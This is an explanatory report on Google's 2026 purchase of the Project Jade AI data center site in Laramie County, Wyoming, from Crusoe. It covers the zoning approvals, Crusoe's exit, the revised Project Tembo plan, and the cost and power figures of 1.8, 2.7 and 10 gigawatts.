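# Google's purchase of the Project Jade data center site in Wyoming

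## What is Project Jade, and who is behind it?

On 6 November 2026 Crusoe, a Denver company that develops AI data centers, announced that Google had acquired its site in southeast Wyoming. Crusoe and the pipeline company Tallgrass Energy had been planning an AI campus there since July 2025. They called it Project Jade, and its initial electric load would be 1.8 gigawatts.

Google had made its own announcement a day earlier in *Investing in Wyoming's infrastructure, energy and workforce* (Walter, 2026), which described a $17 billion investment and the company's first data center in the state. The campus is now called Project Tembo, the name on the county's notice at the site when Google held an open house in September 2026, according to *Google promises to replenish local watershed at open house in Cheyenne* (McCollum, 2026). Nobody has reported a data center or a power plant running there,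 so almost every figure for the campus describes something companies intend to build.

### Why the campus is measured in gigawatts

Companies describe AI data centers by their electric power because power limits how much computing they can do. Floor area is a poor guide to computing capacity, since a cabinet of current AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, while a cabinet of ordinary servers might draw ten. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so more computing needs more cooling. Owners replace the chips every few years but keep the substation, transformers and cooling plant, which engineers size for a given number of megawatts.

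A gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is a unit of power, the rate at which a site uses energy. Multiplying power by time gives the amount of energy used. A campus drawing 1.8 GW around the clock would use 43.2 gigawatt-hours in a day and about 15.8 terawatt-hours in a year. Actual use would be somewhat lower, since no data center runs at full power all the time.

Inside Climate News' *Laramie County approves construction of what could become the largest data center* cites a US Department of Energy estimate that one gigawatt can supply roughly 750,000 to one million average American homes. At that rate, 1.8 GW would supply 1.35 to 1.8 million homes, while Wyoming has about 238,000. But mines, oil fields and other industry use far more of Wyoming's electricity than households do, so a campus can use several times as much power as all the state's homes while using a much smaller multiple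 of the state's total.

Published figures for the Wyoming campus range from 1.8 to 10 GW, partly because writers have confused load, capacity, and plans for later expansion. Load is the power a customer draws, and capacity is the most power a set of plants can produce. A campus that makes its own electricity needs more capacity than load because turbines break down and need maintenance.

### The companies

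A developer finds land, permits and power for a data center, and often builds it for another company to occupy. That tenant is frequently a hyperscaler, a company such as Google or Microsoft that runs computing on a very large scale for its own services and for cloud customers. Developers depend on such tenants because few lenders will provide billions of dollars for a building that nobody has agreed to rent. A utility sells electricity to the homes and businesses in its territory, usually as the only seller, at rates that a state commission must approve. When one new customer wants more power than all the others combined, the utility's existing customers have an interest in who pays for the new plants and lines.

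Crusoe is the developer that started Project Jade with Tallgrass. It began in 2018 by placing generators at oil wells to burn gas that producers would otherwise have flared, and it used the electricity to mine Bitcoin. It later turned to AI but kept the same approach, which Jean (2026), in *Huge Cheyenne Data Center Grows To 2.7 Gigawatts*, describes as finding cheap, underused energy and putting data centers beside it. Its best-known site is a 1.2 GW campus in Abilene, Texas, built for Oracle and OpenAI, according to Power Magazine's *Wyoming Approves Data Center Campus That Includes 2.7 GW*. Crusoe also rents out AI computing, a business the industry calls a neocloud.

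Tallgrass Energy, backed by the investment firm Blackstone, moves natural gas, crude oil, water and carbon dioxide. Its project director, Raymon Williams, told county officials that it has more than 10,000 miles of pipelines and related assets in 14 states, including over 3,000 miles in Wyoming. Jean reported that Tallgrass had invested nearly $1 billion in the state over three years. Its share of Project Jade alone would be $7 billion.

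Black Hills Energy, Cheyenne's electric utility, has a special tariff (a set of regulated terms) for very large customers. News Letter Journal describes the tariff as a way to serve data centers without support from other ratepayers.

American Electric Power (AEP), a large utility group based in Ohio, will build a 702 MW fuel cell plant for Google's site, according to Telecompaper's *Google plans first data centre in Wyoming with carbon capture system*. A fuel cell turns natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Planning documents from 2025 already named Bloom Energy, a California fuel cell manufacturer, as the supplier, according to Power Magazine. Google also lists Related Digital, another data center developer, as a partner.

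Google's involvement became public late. Crusoe and Tallgrass did not name a customer when they announced the campus. Crusoe spokesman Andrew Schmitt would neither confirm nor deny that the site was meant for OpenAI's Stargate program. He said in AP's *Cheyenne to host massive AI data center* that Crusoe was not yet "ready to announce our tenant."

### The place

The site is about eight miles south of Cheyenne, off US 85 and near the Colorado border. It was mostly pasture when the county approved the plans. McCollum describes private farmland, state-owned land and a solar field around it, and a rural subdivision called Hyndman Homesites adjoins the project area. Cheyenne's mayor welcomed the campus, but the site is outside the city limits, so the Laramie County commissioners had authority over land use.

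Microsoft has run data centers in Cheyenne since 2012, and in July 2025 Meta was close to finishing one there that it had announced at $800 million. AP attributes the area's appeal to cool weather, which helps keep computers from overheating, and to cheap electricity in a state that exports almost three-fifths of what it generates. In Wyoming Public Media's *Cheyenne mayor welcomes 1.8 gigawatt data center*, Mayor Patrick Collins also cited the fiber-optic cables that follow Interstate 80. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) was evaluating about 3,670 more acres at four potential sites in the area.

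Cheap grid power mattered less to Jade than to its neighbors because the developers planned to generate their own electricity. The gas pipelines mattered most to them. When Williams explained the choice of site to the county, he put "reliable access to natural gas pipeline infrastructure" first, ahead of the railway, the interstate, the fiber network and the local workforce. A carbon dioxide pipeline also runs nearby and could one day carry the power plants' emissions away for underground storage. Tallgrass owns these pipelines, and the developers said in their announcement that they would use the company's existing gas and water assets in Wyoming. The site therefore suited these two companies at least as well as it would have suited other data center builders.

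### From announcement to approval

Crusoe and Tallgrass announced the campus on 24 July 2025 (Crusoe, 2025). They promised a 1.8 GW campus, designed so that it could grow to 10 GW, with electricity from natural gas and "future renewable energy developments" in the region. They gave no address, price, tenant or construction date. Governor Mark Gordon and both of Wyoming's US senators praised the project in the release, and Gordon called it exciting news for the state's gas producers.

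Local support formed quickly. In late August, about two weeks before the first zoning hearing, county commission chairman Gunnar Malm met representatives of both companies, Senator Cynthia Lummis and the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency to discuss the project. In its account of the meeting, Laramie County (2025) presented the campus as directly supporting President Trump's AI Action Plan.

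The county had to rezone the land before anyone could build on it. Laramie County's *Planning Commission on 2025-09-11 3:30 PM* (2025) shows that the planning commission, which makes recommendations on such requests, considered the change on 11 September. The elected commissioners held their own hearing on 7 October. Laramie County's *Board of County Commissioners on 2025-10-07 3:30 PM* (2025) lists the item as a change from the county's general "Land Use" zone to a Planned Unit Development, a category in which one large tract gets its own rules. The commissioners approved it unanimously, WyoFile reported, creating the Switchgrass Industrial Park, which covers 1,375 acres, or a little over two square miles.

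Rezoning allowed this kind of use. It did not settle what would stand where, which is the business of a site plan, and the developers brought two of those to the commissioners on 6 January 2026. Laramie County's *Board of County Commissioners on 2026-01-06 3:30 PM* (2026) scheduled a single public hearing for both, with a separate motion for each. Both passed, again unanimously. New Project Media's *Crusoe, Tallgrass receive Laramie County, WY approvals* gives the contents from the county filings:

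| | Project Jade | BFC Power and Cheyenne Power Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Crusoe | Tallgrass |
| Land | 600 acres | 659 acres |
| What it would contain | Five data center buildings, two support buildings, emergency generators | Fuel cells, two combined-cycle gas turbines, smaller simple-cycle turbines, a substation |
| Developers' estimate of cost | More than $40 billion | More than $7 billion |

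A combined-cycle plant generates extra electricity by using its gas turbine's waste heat to make steam, which a simple-cycle plant does not do. Crusoe planned to build its half in six phases, starting with roads, drainage ponds and utility lines and ending with the fifth data center. Tallgrass marked two zones on its land for future development, but anything built there would need separate approval. The commissioners were therefore never asked to approve the 10 GW campus announced in July.

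Much of the hearing concerned national issues. Drew Perkins, the governor's chief of staff, told the commissioners that federal officials regarded AI as a race with China that the country must not lose. Malm then described the data center as the county's next contribution to national defense, alongside F.E. Warren Air Force Base, the nuclear missile base at Cheyenne. He also gave local reasons. In Wyoming Public Media's *Laramie County commission unanimously approves massive AI data center* (2026), he said that Wyoming gas would be used in the state instead of leaving it, that residents' energy bills would not be affected and that cooling would need very little water. His fellow commissioner Ty Zwonitzer said the project checked "all of the boxes."

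The neighbors were more worried about groundwater. The developers proposed deep wells, drilled past the Ogallala Aquifer, which holds drinking water, into the Lance Formation beneath it. Randy Fox, president of the Hyndman Homesites Homeowners Association, asked whether the state had the data to show that the drilling would not harm the aquifer. "You don’t know until you punch a hole in it what you’re dealing with," he said, according to Inside Climate News. Another resident, Thomas White, asked how much water the wells would take and what would happen if one leaked. The association had already sent the commissioners a letter about traffic, noise, light, turbine emissions, odors, wastewater ponds and wildlife. The letter asked for conditions on the site plan, not a vote against it, and said, "We accept the inevitability of the project." Other neighbors urged the commissioners to reconsider.

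The developers only partly answered questions about water. Matt Field, Crusoe's chief real estate officer, said that filling the data center's sealed cooling loop would take about as much water as 20 households use, and that the loop would then need less than three households' worth a year. His figures did not include the power plant, which, according to New Project Media, would have a separate cooling system fed by on-site wells. Williams promised that Tallgrass would follow the state engineer's rules for the wells.

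Electricity raised a similar doubt. Field described the plan as "bring your own power", meaning that the campus would run on its own plants, behind the meter, without buying electricity through a utility. State senator Cale Case, speaking to Jean, asked what would happen when those plants failed. If the campus then turned to the grid, he said, Black Hills might have to buy expensive power at short notice, and its other customers would need protection. Perkins told the commissioners that the campus would probably connect to the grid eventually and that state law would make the developers pay the extra cost. By November 2026, Crusoe's description of the campus listed grid power alongside fuel cells and gas turbines.

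The January votes required the developers to answer outstanding comments from government agencies, record easements (rights to cross or use land) and secure their final regulatory approvals before construction could begin. Malm still expected construction to start within 60 to 90 days, and Crusoe's schedule called for the first building to be operating by the last quarter of 2027. Ten months later, when Crusoe announced the sale to Google, its chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, described the company's work in Wyoming as "pre-construction efforts."

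## Why did Crusoe leave the project?

Crusoe probably stopped work on the Wyoming campus around April 2026, after Google, its prospective tenant, decided to continue without Crusoe. Neither company announced this at the time. The news came out over three days in June, in statements that seemed to contradict one another. Crusoe has said its customer asked it to stop. People who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously cited cost and timetable, the only reasons anyone has offered for that request.

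### Three days in June

On Tuesday 9 June, Crusoe (2026) announced that it had contracts for 4.9 GW of AI infrastructure. It listed five campuses for hyperscale customers, four in Texas and one in Missouri, but not the Wyoming site. Bloomberg's *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site* (2026) quoted a separate company statement about that site: "At the request of our customer, Crusoe has paused its development activities." Crusoe did not name the customer. Tallgrass, its partner of almost a year, later said it had learned of the statement by reading Bloomberg.

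The utility's parent company, Black Hills Corp. (2026), responded the next morning, before the stock market opened. It said that Crusoe was "no longer the development partner" and that Black Hills was working directly with the data center customer and expected service to begin in early 2028. Its chief executive, Linn Evans, said, "The 1.8-gigawatt project has not been paused."

Tallgrass gave a local reporter the same account. In *Partner Pulling Out Doesn’t Slow Huge 2.7GW Cheyenne Project Jade Data Center*, Jean (2026) reports that Tallgrass officials, who spoke on background and were not named, described the project as going "full steam ahead" and insisted that work had never stopped. They told her that Crusoe's exit would change only the sign on the buildings and that the client was the same.

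The statements from Crusoe and Black Hills can both be true, because Crusoe was describing its own development activities and Evans was describing the project. They differ on whether Crusoe might return, since a company that has paused may start again and one that is "no longer the development partner" presumably won't. Both companies also had investors to consider. Jean reported that Crusoe was working on a funding round of more than $10 billion ahead of a widely expected stock market listing, and losing a campus would have looked bad beside that day's news of 4.9 GW. Evans had been telling shareholders that the Cheyenne project was a significant opportunity, and a headline about a pause put that in doubt.

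The power plant and the data center were also separate jobs. Tallgrass officials told Jean that earthmoving had already begun for their power plant, while Crusoe was responsible for the data center buildings. The builder DPR Construction held the stormwater permit for the data center part of the campus. A contractor needs this permit before it can clear a large site. The permit ended on 8 June, the day before Crusoe's statement, and no new one replaced it at the time. So it is plausible that work on the power plant never stopped, but less likely that work on the data center continued throughout.

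Bloomberg published a fuller account on 11 June, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. They identified the customer as Google and said it had raised concerns about what the project would cost and how long it would take under Crusoe. Benedict Collins summarized that report for the technology site TechRadar in *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center*. He added that, according to Crusoe's spokesperson, a Crusoe subsidiary had obtained the local approvals. Crusoe therefore still had something to sell, and Collins expected the remaining partners to buy the company out.

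### When the exit happened

Crusoe did not say in June when its pause had begun. Other people's dates narrow it down.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | Crusoe presents its data center plan to the county commissioners | Laramie County |
| About 10 April | Crusoe leaves, "roughly two months" before 10 June | Tallgrass officials, to Jean |
| April | Black Hills' Wyoming utility signs an agreement with the customer to procure generating equipment | Black Hills Corp. |
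| Early May | County officials meet Google | County planning director, at a hearing on 14 May |
| 8 June | The data center's stormwater permit ends | Permit file |
| 9 June | Crusoe says it has paused its activities | Bloomberg |
| 30 June | Google files a site plan with its own subsidiary as developer and owner | Google's filing with the county |
| 8 July | The county tells residents that Crusoe has withdrawn | County memorandum |

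The April date comes only from unnamed Tallgrass officials, and Jean's article is slightly inconsistent about it. Jean writes in one place that Crusoe left "roughly two months ago" and in another that it left "early this year". Crusoe was still presenting the project to the county in January, so it could have left at any time between then and mid-April. However, Tallgrass was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to invent an earlier departure.

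The equipment agreement is weaker evidence for an April exit than it seems, even though the utility signed it with the customer and not with Crusoe. In Black Hills Corp.'s *Q2 2026 Black Hills Corporation Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Scotiabank analyst Andrew Weisel asked about Crusoe, and Evans replied that the utility had made a point of negotiating with the "hyperscale end user" from "essentially day one". If so, Google would have signed the April agreement whether or not Crusoe was still involved.

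The county's May meeting with Google is more telling. Until then, the county had dealt with Crusoe, which would not name its tenant. On 14 May, the planning director told the hearing that "we met with Google last week", and a county letter the following week disclosed that the county had a confidentiality agreement only with Crusoe. Direct talks with the tenant, without a confidentiality agreement, fit a handover already under way a month before Crusoe mentioned any pause.

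Crusoe seems to have stopped work in the spring, but its subsidiary still held the approvals in June, and Crusoe did not announce the sale of its site to Google until November. The clearest official description of its position came in July, when the county said that Crusoe "has withdrawn from the project". The county did not say whether Crusoe had withdrawn by choice.

### Cost and timetable

Jean wrote on 11 June that nobody was saying publicly why Crusoe had left, or whether the client had asked it to go. Crusoe did not answer her questions. It told Bloomberg that the customer had asked it to stop, which is the closest thing to an explanation on the record. The statement is significant because a developer has little to gain by announcing such a request. Within three weeks of that statement, Google had listed itself as the campus's developer, which supports Crusoe's account. Crusoe did not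 say in the statement why the customer made the request.

Bloomberg's sources gave an explanation for Crusoe's exit, and they have some credibility because they correctly named Google when Crusoe, Tallgrass and Black Hills would not. They were less reliable about what would happen next. They said Google was close to a deal with the remaining partners to buy computing from the site, but in Google's filing on 30 June it was the owner of the data center. Plans may have changed in between. The sources could also have known who the customer was without knowing why it was unhappy, and nobody has put the complaint about cost or timetable on the record.

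Some published dates suggest that the schedule was slipping. In February, Black Hills' managers were still talking about serving the campus from the first quarter of 2027. By June the date had moved back about a year, to early 2028, although the company described the project as progressing "as planned". The change would have mattered to a tenant that wanted computing quickly. But these dates are for electricity service, which depends on turbines, a substation and contracts that the utility was still negotiating in August. No one has publicly blamed Crusoe for the change. Evans told Weisel that Crusoe's exit had caused no delay, but he did not say whether Crusoe had caused any before it left.

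Cost is harder to check, because Bloomberg's sources gave no figure to compare with Crusoe's estimate of more than $40 billion for its half of the campus. Power was another large expense. Carson Kearl, who analyzes data centers for the energy data firm Enverus, told Jean that power would cost more than $100 per megawatt-hour for a campus building its own supply, and even more if the campus captured its carbon dioxide. But the cost of power cannot explain much of Crusoe's departure, because Tallgrass, the company developing the power plant, stayed. If Google turned against Crusoe over cost, the dispute was more likely about the buildings, or about what Crusoe would charge for developing them.

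Bloomberg also reported Crusoe's side. The company had been in exclusive talks over the site but had no signed agreement, and a person familiar with its business said its proposed budget was within the customer's range. The lack of a signed agreement is consistent with the list of contracts Crusoe published on 9 June, which does not include Wyoming. It also means that "our customer" in the statement of the same day referred to a company Crusoe hoped to sign. Because there was no lease, Google could have ended the talks without having to show that Crusoe had broken any promise.

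The point about the budget and the complaint about cost each rest on an anonymous source, and both could be true. A price can be within a buyer's budget and still be higher than the buyer would like, particularly if the buyer thinks it could build for less. The person's defense also does not address the timetable.

### The trouble at Abilene

Bloomberg connected customers' doubts about Crusoe with its experience at Abilene, its showcase campus in Texas. One problem there was an outage in early 2026, when, according to Tom's Hardware, winter weather disrupted liquid-cooling equipment and forced several buildings offline for days. Liquid cooling carries heat away from AI chips through pipes, and the servers have to shut down when it fails. Tom's Hardware also wrote that reliability problems had strained relations between Crusoe and Oracle, which leases the campus for OpenAI, though both companies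 said they were still working well together. The size of the outage is uncertain because "several buildings" is hard to reconcile with other reports from March that only two of the eight were finished.

Bloomberg also reported in June that Crusoe had struggled to run gas generators at the site. Oracle replied that Crusoe remained a reliable partner. Oracle was still waiting for most of its buildings, so it had good reason to stay on friendly terms in public.

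Both problems are relevant to Wyoming, but the outage matters more than the generators. The Cheyenne data center would also use liquid cooling, and winters there are colder than in Abilene. Crusoe was responsible for designing the buildings, so a tenant could reasonably have asked what it had learned from the outage. Tallgrass, not Crusoe, would develop the Wyoming gas plant. Google kept Tallgrass, which had the turbines, as a partner when it parted with Crusoe.

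Abilene's schedule may have mattered as much as its outages. As of March, the six remaining buildings were due by the middle of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. On 9 June, about three weeks before that deadline, Crusoe was still building all six. This does not prove that Crusoe missed the date, but it makes it easier to understand why a company considering a campus with one and a half times Abilene's power, to be built on pasture, would worry about timing.

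Oracle and OpenAI also turned down more capacity at Abilene, but this is little evidence against Crusoe. The two companies had discussed expanding the site from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW, but they never completed the lease and dropped the plan in early March. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) attributed this to drawn-out negotiations over financing and to OpenAI's changing needs. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* reported another reason, that the extra power was at least a year away, and said OpenAI preferred to put Nvidia's next generation of chips in a different data center. Sachin Katti, an executive in charge of expanding OpenAI's computing capacity, said of the Abilene site that the company had "considered expanding it further" but decided to put the capacity elsewhere.

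Of those reasons, only the wait for power concerns something a developer is supposed to provide. Other companies wanted the space. Bloomberg reported that Meta was considering a lease and that Nvidia was helping with the discussions, and before the end of March Microsoft had taken over the expansion that OpenAI declined, according to Fortune (2026). By June, Crusoe had broken ground on a 900 MW campus for Microsoft in Abilene. The events of that winter did not deter Microsoft, which signed with Crusoe at about the time Crusoe was losing the Wyoming project.

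Bloomberg reported that Oracle had looked at the Wyoming project at an earlier stage, so the speculation in 2025 that the campus was for OpenAI's Stargate program was plausible. It is not publicly known how serious Oracle's interest was or why it went no further.

### Crusoe's account in November

When Google bought the site, Crusoe described its departure differently. In its announcement of 6 November, it said the sale marked "the completion of Crusoe's engagement in pre-development work", meaning choosing the site, winning government approvals and planning the power supply. Lochmiller described the company's contribution as "origination, entitlement, and de-risking" (entitlement is the industry's word for getting permission to build). Crusoe did not mention a pause or a customer's request in the announcement.

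This is a fair list of what Crusoe did. The county approved its plans, and the power strategy with Tallgrass survived its exit. Some developers make a business of getting permits for a site and then selling it to a company that will build. But Crusoe presented itself to Laramie County as the company that would build the data center when it asked the commissioners for permission in January. In June it said it had paused at its customer's request, which a company that has completed its task would not usually say.

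Crusoe had a good reason not to dwell on the difference: whatever Google objected to in Wyoming, it was still willing to have Crusoe build for it. In the same announcement, Crusoe said it was developing another campus for Google, already under construction near Amarillo, Texas.

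## What exactly did Google buy in November 2026?

Google most likely bought Crusoe's rights in the data center project, along with its approvals and planning work, but not the land. A Tallgrass company owned the land in August, according to the research newsletter measuredai, and no account of the sale has cited a deed, lease or later filing showing who holds it now. The companies did not disclose a price. The purchase did not include the power plants planned next door, where Tallgrass will own the gas turbines and AEP the fuel cells.

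### How Google took control

Google applied to build the campus in its own name more than four months before Crusoe announced the sale. In the site plan it filed with the county on 30 June, Google said it would be "the developer and owner of the project" through a wholly owned subsidiary, Jupiter Star Holdings LLC. Large companies often develop data centers through subsidiaries with unrelated names, partly to hide their identity while they negotiate, but Google was evidently no longer hiding its identity by then.

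An applicant that doesn't own the land normally needs the owner's consent, so Tallgrass had presumably accepted Google as Crusoe's replacement by the end of June. On 8 July, the county notified residents that Crusoe had withdrawn, that Google was behind the project, and that the project was now called Project Tembo. The trade press reported this within a week. Oladimeji (2026), in *Google Revealed As Customer Behind 2.7GW Data Center Campus Near Cheyenne, Wyoming*, reported that Jupiter Star had taken over development.

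Google was more guarded with the state's utility regulator. In a 5 August petition to join a case about what Black Hills may charge large customers, it wrote only that it "is considering development of data center facilities in Cheyenne". This is consistent with the June filing, because a site plan is a request for permission to build and does not oblige anyone to do so. Google also had not yet settled its power supply. Its contract with Black Hills took effect in September, according to Baxtel's *Google*, a listing in a data center directory. Google announced its $17 billion investment on 5 November, and Crusoe announced the sale the next day.

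Crusoe gave no date for the sale, so it could have closed at any time between the summer and early November. A closing after September would make commercial sense because a data center site is worth much less without a power contract, but neither company has confirmed that timing.

### What Crusoe had to sell

The Lazy D Grazing Association had held the site as ranch land since 1965. On 4 December 2025 it transferred the whole industrial park, with several square miles around it, to Cheyenne Power Hub, LLC, which belongs to Tallgrass. It used a warranty deed, in which the seller guarantees that its title is good. The transfer included the lots meant for the data center, so Crusoe's partner, Tallgrass, already owned them when Crusoe asked the county commissioners to approve its buildings a month later. In July 2026 Tallgrass bought about 640 more acres from Lazy D, southeast of the park.

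Crusoe therefore had no land to sell in November, unless Tallgrass had transferred some to it after August, which nobody has reported. It did have the local approvals, if its spokesperson was right in June that a Crusoe subsidiary had obtained them, but their value to Google is unclear. Zoning generally stays with the land, so the change that the county approved without conditions in October 2025 would have served any later developer. The January site plan was specific to Crusoe's buildings, and Google had already submitted a different one.

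The approvals were useful to Google mostly because they could save time and resolve a conflict over the site. Google could ask the county to revise a project the commissioners had already accepted, which is easier than proposing a new one. Crusoe's subsidiary also held an approved plan for the same lots Google planned to use, and buying Crusoe out would remove that conflict.

Crusoe may also have had a contractual right to use the land. Companies that develop a site together usually agree on who may occupy which part, often through a lease or an option (a right to buy later on agreed terms). If Tallgrass gave Crusoe such a right, Crusoe could have passed it to Google, and "Crusoe's data center site" would be a natural name for it. Tallgrass leased another 86.8 acres in the park to AEP for the fuel cells in January 2026 and kept ownership of the land. Google could have a similar lease, though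 neither Tallgrass nor Google has announced one.

It is also possible that Google now owns the land. Tallgrass could have sold it the lots directly in the autumn, when Google settled with Crusoe. The June filing doesn't show who owns the land, because a company can own a project and its buildings on somebody else's land. In August measuredai concluded that Google had four buildings "on ground held by Tallgrass". A sale would normally leave a deed in the county's public records, but a lease is harder to trace because the parties can keep most of its terms private.

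The land would be a very small part of a $17 billion budget, but its ownership affects how much control Google has. If Google leases the land, its landlord is also the company building the gas plant that will supply much of its electricity. The length of the lease would matter a great deal because the buildings are meant to last for decades.

The companies did not disclose the terms, according to *Google acquires Wyoming data center site from AI infrastructure firm Crusoe* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. Nothing else published gives a basis for estimating the price. Google could have paid a large development fee, or little more than Crusoe's costs.

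### The revised campus

Google's plan is about a quarter smaller than the one the commissioners approved in January.

| | Crusoe's plan | Google's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data center buildings | Five | Four |
| Total floor area | 4.0 million square feet | 3.08 million square feet |
| Other buildings | Two support buildings | Office, logistics and network buildings |
| First data center in operation | Last quarter of 2027 | 2028 |

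The four data centers account for 2.84 million square feet of Google's total. The campus will also have batteries. According to measuredai, they are on Google's side of the meter, unlike the power plants.

Recent descriptions put the data center site at 716 acres, while the county filings in January put it at 600. The larger figure is probably a fuller count of the same lots, because the 716 acres and Tallgrass's 659 add up to the 1,375 acres of the industrial park, whose boundaries have not changed.

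Google cut the floor area, but no cut in the electric load has been published, and Black Hills still gave the load as 1.8 GW in August. If the new floor area and the load are both right, power per square foot rises from about 450 watts to about 580. Google may be planning to pack its computers more tightly than Crusoe did, or one of the two figures may be out of date.

The buildings would open one at a time. Baxtel lists the first for 2028. Cleanview's *Google Project Tembo*, a listing from a commercial project tracker, gives 2029 for the second and 2030 for the third, with 636,000 square feet each. It lists the last for 2031, with 930,000 square feet. Subtracting those three buildings from Google's total leaves about 640,000 square feet for the first, so the floor areas are consistent with the county filing.

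The opening dates are less reliable. Cleanview also lists a power capacity for each building, and these capacities are almost exactly proportional to floor area, which suggests that the tracker divided up a total and did not have separate figures from Google. It may have spread out the opening dates in a similar way. The final year has better support, because Laramie County's planning director has also said that construction will run to 2031.

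The Russian technology reporter Авдеев (2026) wrote in *Google купила у Crusoe площадку Project Jade для ИИ ЦОД* that power deliveries would begin in late 2027 and that the campus would reach its maximum load in 2030, a year before Cleanview expects its largest building to open. The campus can't reach its maximum load without that building, so either the building is due earlier than Cleanview expects or the 2030 figure refers to less than the full campus.

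### What Related Digital does

Google named four partners in November. Tallgrass, Black Hills and AEP have known roles in supplying power. The fourth, Related Digital, develops and invests in data centers, but neither Google nor Related Digital has publicly explained what Related Digital will do at this site.

Related Digital's other work gives some idea of the possibilities. It is building a $16 billion campus for Oracle in Saline Township, Michigan. According to Bank of America's *Related Digital Announces Financing for $16 Billion Oracle Data Center Project* (2026), Related Digital and Blackstone funds provided the equity, and funds run by the bond manager PIMCO led the long-term debt. Related Digital therefore already had a business relationship with Blackstone, which also owns Google's neighbor, Tallgrass.

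Related Digital could be managing construction of the data centers for a fee, which is part of the job Crusoe was expected to do. This seems the most likely explanation, since the other three partners all work on the power supply and Google has said that it will be the developer and owner. Related Digital could also be helping to finance the buildings. 中财网's *谷歌将投资170亿美元 在怀俄明州建设其首个数据中心* (2026), a brief Chinese news item, reported that Google had signed binding agreements with all four partners and was providing the $17 billion itself, which would reduce the need for an outside investor. No other report has confirmed either point.

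Related Digital also has its own campus in Cheyenne, which is easy to confuse with Google's. According to Related Digital's *Cheyenne*, the company's campus covers 115 acres and could grow to 420 MW. The first building, already under construction, is for CoreWeave, a neocloud. In a July article about Project Tembo, Oladimeji mentioned Related Digital only as the developer of its own Cheyenne campus.

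### What the money covers

Published figures for the Wyoming project include $17 billion, $7 billion and $50 billion. They come from different companies at different times, and they do not all describe the same plan.

The $17 billion appears to be Google's spending alone, though reports differ on whether it includes the partners' spending. According to Reuters' *Google plans $17 billion Wyoming data center amid rising threats of curbs* (2026), Google itself will invest the money. Telecompaper wrote that the project "with" the four partners represents a $17 billion investment, which could include their spending. Other spending figures support Reuters' account. Tallgrass expects to spend more than $7 billion on its power complex, so a shared total would leave less than $10 billion for four very large data centers. Crusoe had expected to spend over $40 billion on five.

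Even if all $17 billion is for the data centers, it is well under half of Crusoe's estimate, and one fewer building cannot explain the difference. Computer chips might, since they can cost more than the building that houses them and it is not clear whether either company counted them. As a rough comparison, the first phase of Related Digital's campus costs $1.2 billion for 88 MW of computing equipment, or about $13.6 million per megawatt. Developers' figures of this kind normally leave out the tenant's chips. At that rate, $17 billion would pay for buildings, wiring and cooling for about 1.25 GW of computers, which is most of what a campus with a 1.8 GW load could hold, since cooling uses part of the power. So the figure is plausible for the buildings and their equipment, with little left over for chips.

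Google may also have counted only the first several years of spending. MATR's *Google Commits $17 Billion to Wyoming Data Center Expansion* (2026), a summary of a WyoFile report, notes that Google has not said when it will finish spending the full amount. MATR also mistakenly describes the project as a 702 MW data center; 702 MW is the capacity of AEP's fuel cell plant.

Tallgrass's $7 billion estimate is for the Cheyenne Power Hub. In January, it covered a site plan that included both gas turbines and fuel cells. AEP has since taken ownership of the fuel cells and expects to spend $4 billion on them. It is unclear whether Tallgrass's figure still includes any of that spending, so adding the two figures could count some equipment twice.

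The $50 billion figure describes the old plan. Sacra's *Crusoe's Project Jade AI Campus*, a research firm's company profile, uses it for Project Jade as a whole. It appears to be the rounded-up sum of the two January estimates, more than $40 billion for Crusoe's part and more than $7 billion for Tallgrass's. Nobody has published an equivalent total for Project Tembo. The $50 billion includes the power complex and the $17 billion probably doesn't, so comparing them doesn't show that the project has shrunk.

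### The state of construction

Work has started around the data center site, but nobody has reported construction of the data centers themselves. Tallgrass began building a 7.2-mile gas pipeline to the power complex in March 2026, and crews were laying pipe in July. Work on a new Black Hills substation, which Google is paying for, began on 10 June. The first large parts for the gas turbines were due to arrive in July.

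The data center lots were further behind. In August, measuredai still knew of no replacement for the stormwater permit that had ended in June. That month, *LC Data Centers 8.4.2026* (2026), a map from Cheyenne LEADS, the area's economic development organization, listed "Tallgrass/Tembo" among ten planned data center sites in Laramie County.

The November announcements did little to change this. MATR reported that Tallgrass was preparing a one-square-mile site and that groundbreaking was expected soon. The site is about the same size as the 659-acre power complex, so this may be the earthmoving for the power plant that Tallgrass officials described to Jean in June. Авдеев's article of 11 November first called the campus a data center under construction, but later said that it was still only a plan and that no computing capacity had opened there. In late November Baxtel still listed the first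 building as planned, citing press reports that large-scale grading could begin by the end of 2026 and construction of the buildings in 2027.

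## Is the campus 1.8, 2.7 or 10 gigawatts?

Google's data centers would draw about 1.8 GW when complete. The power plants and grid connection planned to serve them add up to about 2.7 GW. Crusoe and Tallgrass said in 2025 that the campus could grow to 10 GW, but nobody has published a plan for that, and the county has not approved one.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1.8 GW | The load of the data centers |
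| About 2.7 GW | All the generating resources planned for the campus, reserves included |
| 10 GW | A possible later size |
| 702 MW | AEP's fuel cell plant |
| 1.16 GW | Tallgrass's two largest gas turbines, at Cheyenne's altitude |

### What the 2.7 GW contains

Much of the confusion dates from January 2026, when Raymon Williams of Tallgrass told the county commissioners that his company would build turbines and fuel cells to supply up to 2.7 GW. Jean reported that the data center had grown by 50% since its announcement. But Williams was describing the power plants, and in June Black Hills Corp. still called the campus a 1.8 GW project. Oladimeji repeated the mistake in a July headline about a "2.7GW Data Center Campus".

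The utility's contracts with Google now give the 2.7 GW figure a firmer basis. According to Enerdata's *Black Hills signs deal with Google to supply 2.7 GW* (2026), the contracts run through 2048, and the project needs a "total resource portfolio" of about 2.7 GW. Авдеев divides this into up to 590 MW through the public grid and about 2.1 GW from other companies' plants on a private microgrid, a local network with its own generators. The total is the same as in January, but Williams had spoken only of turbines and fuel cells that Tallgrass would build, whereas more than a fifth of the power could now come through the grid.

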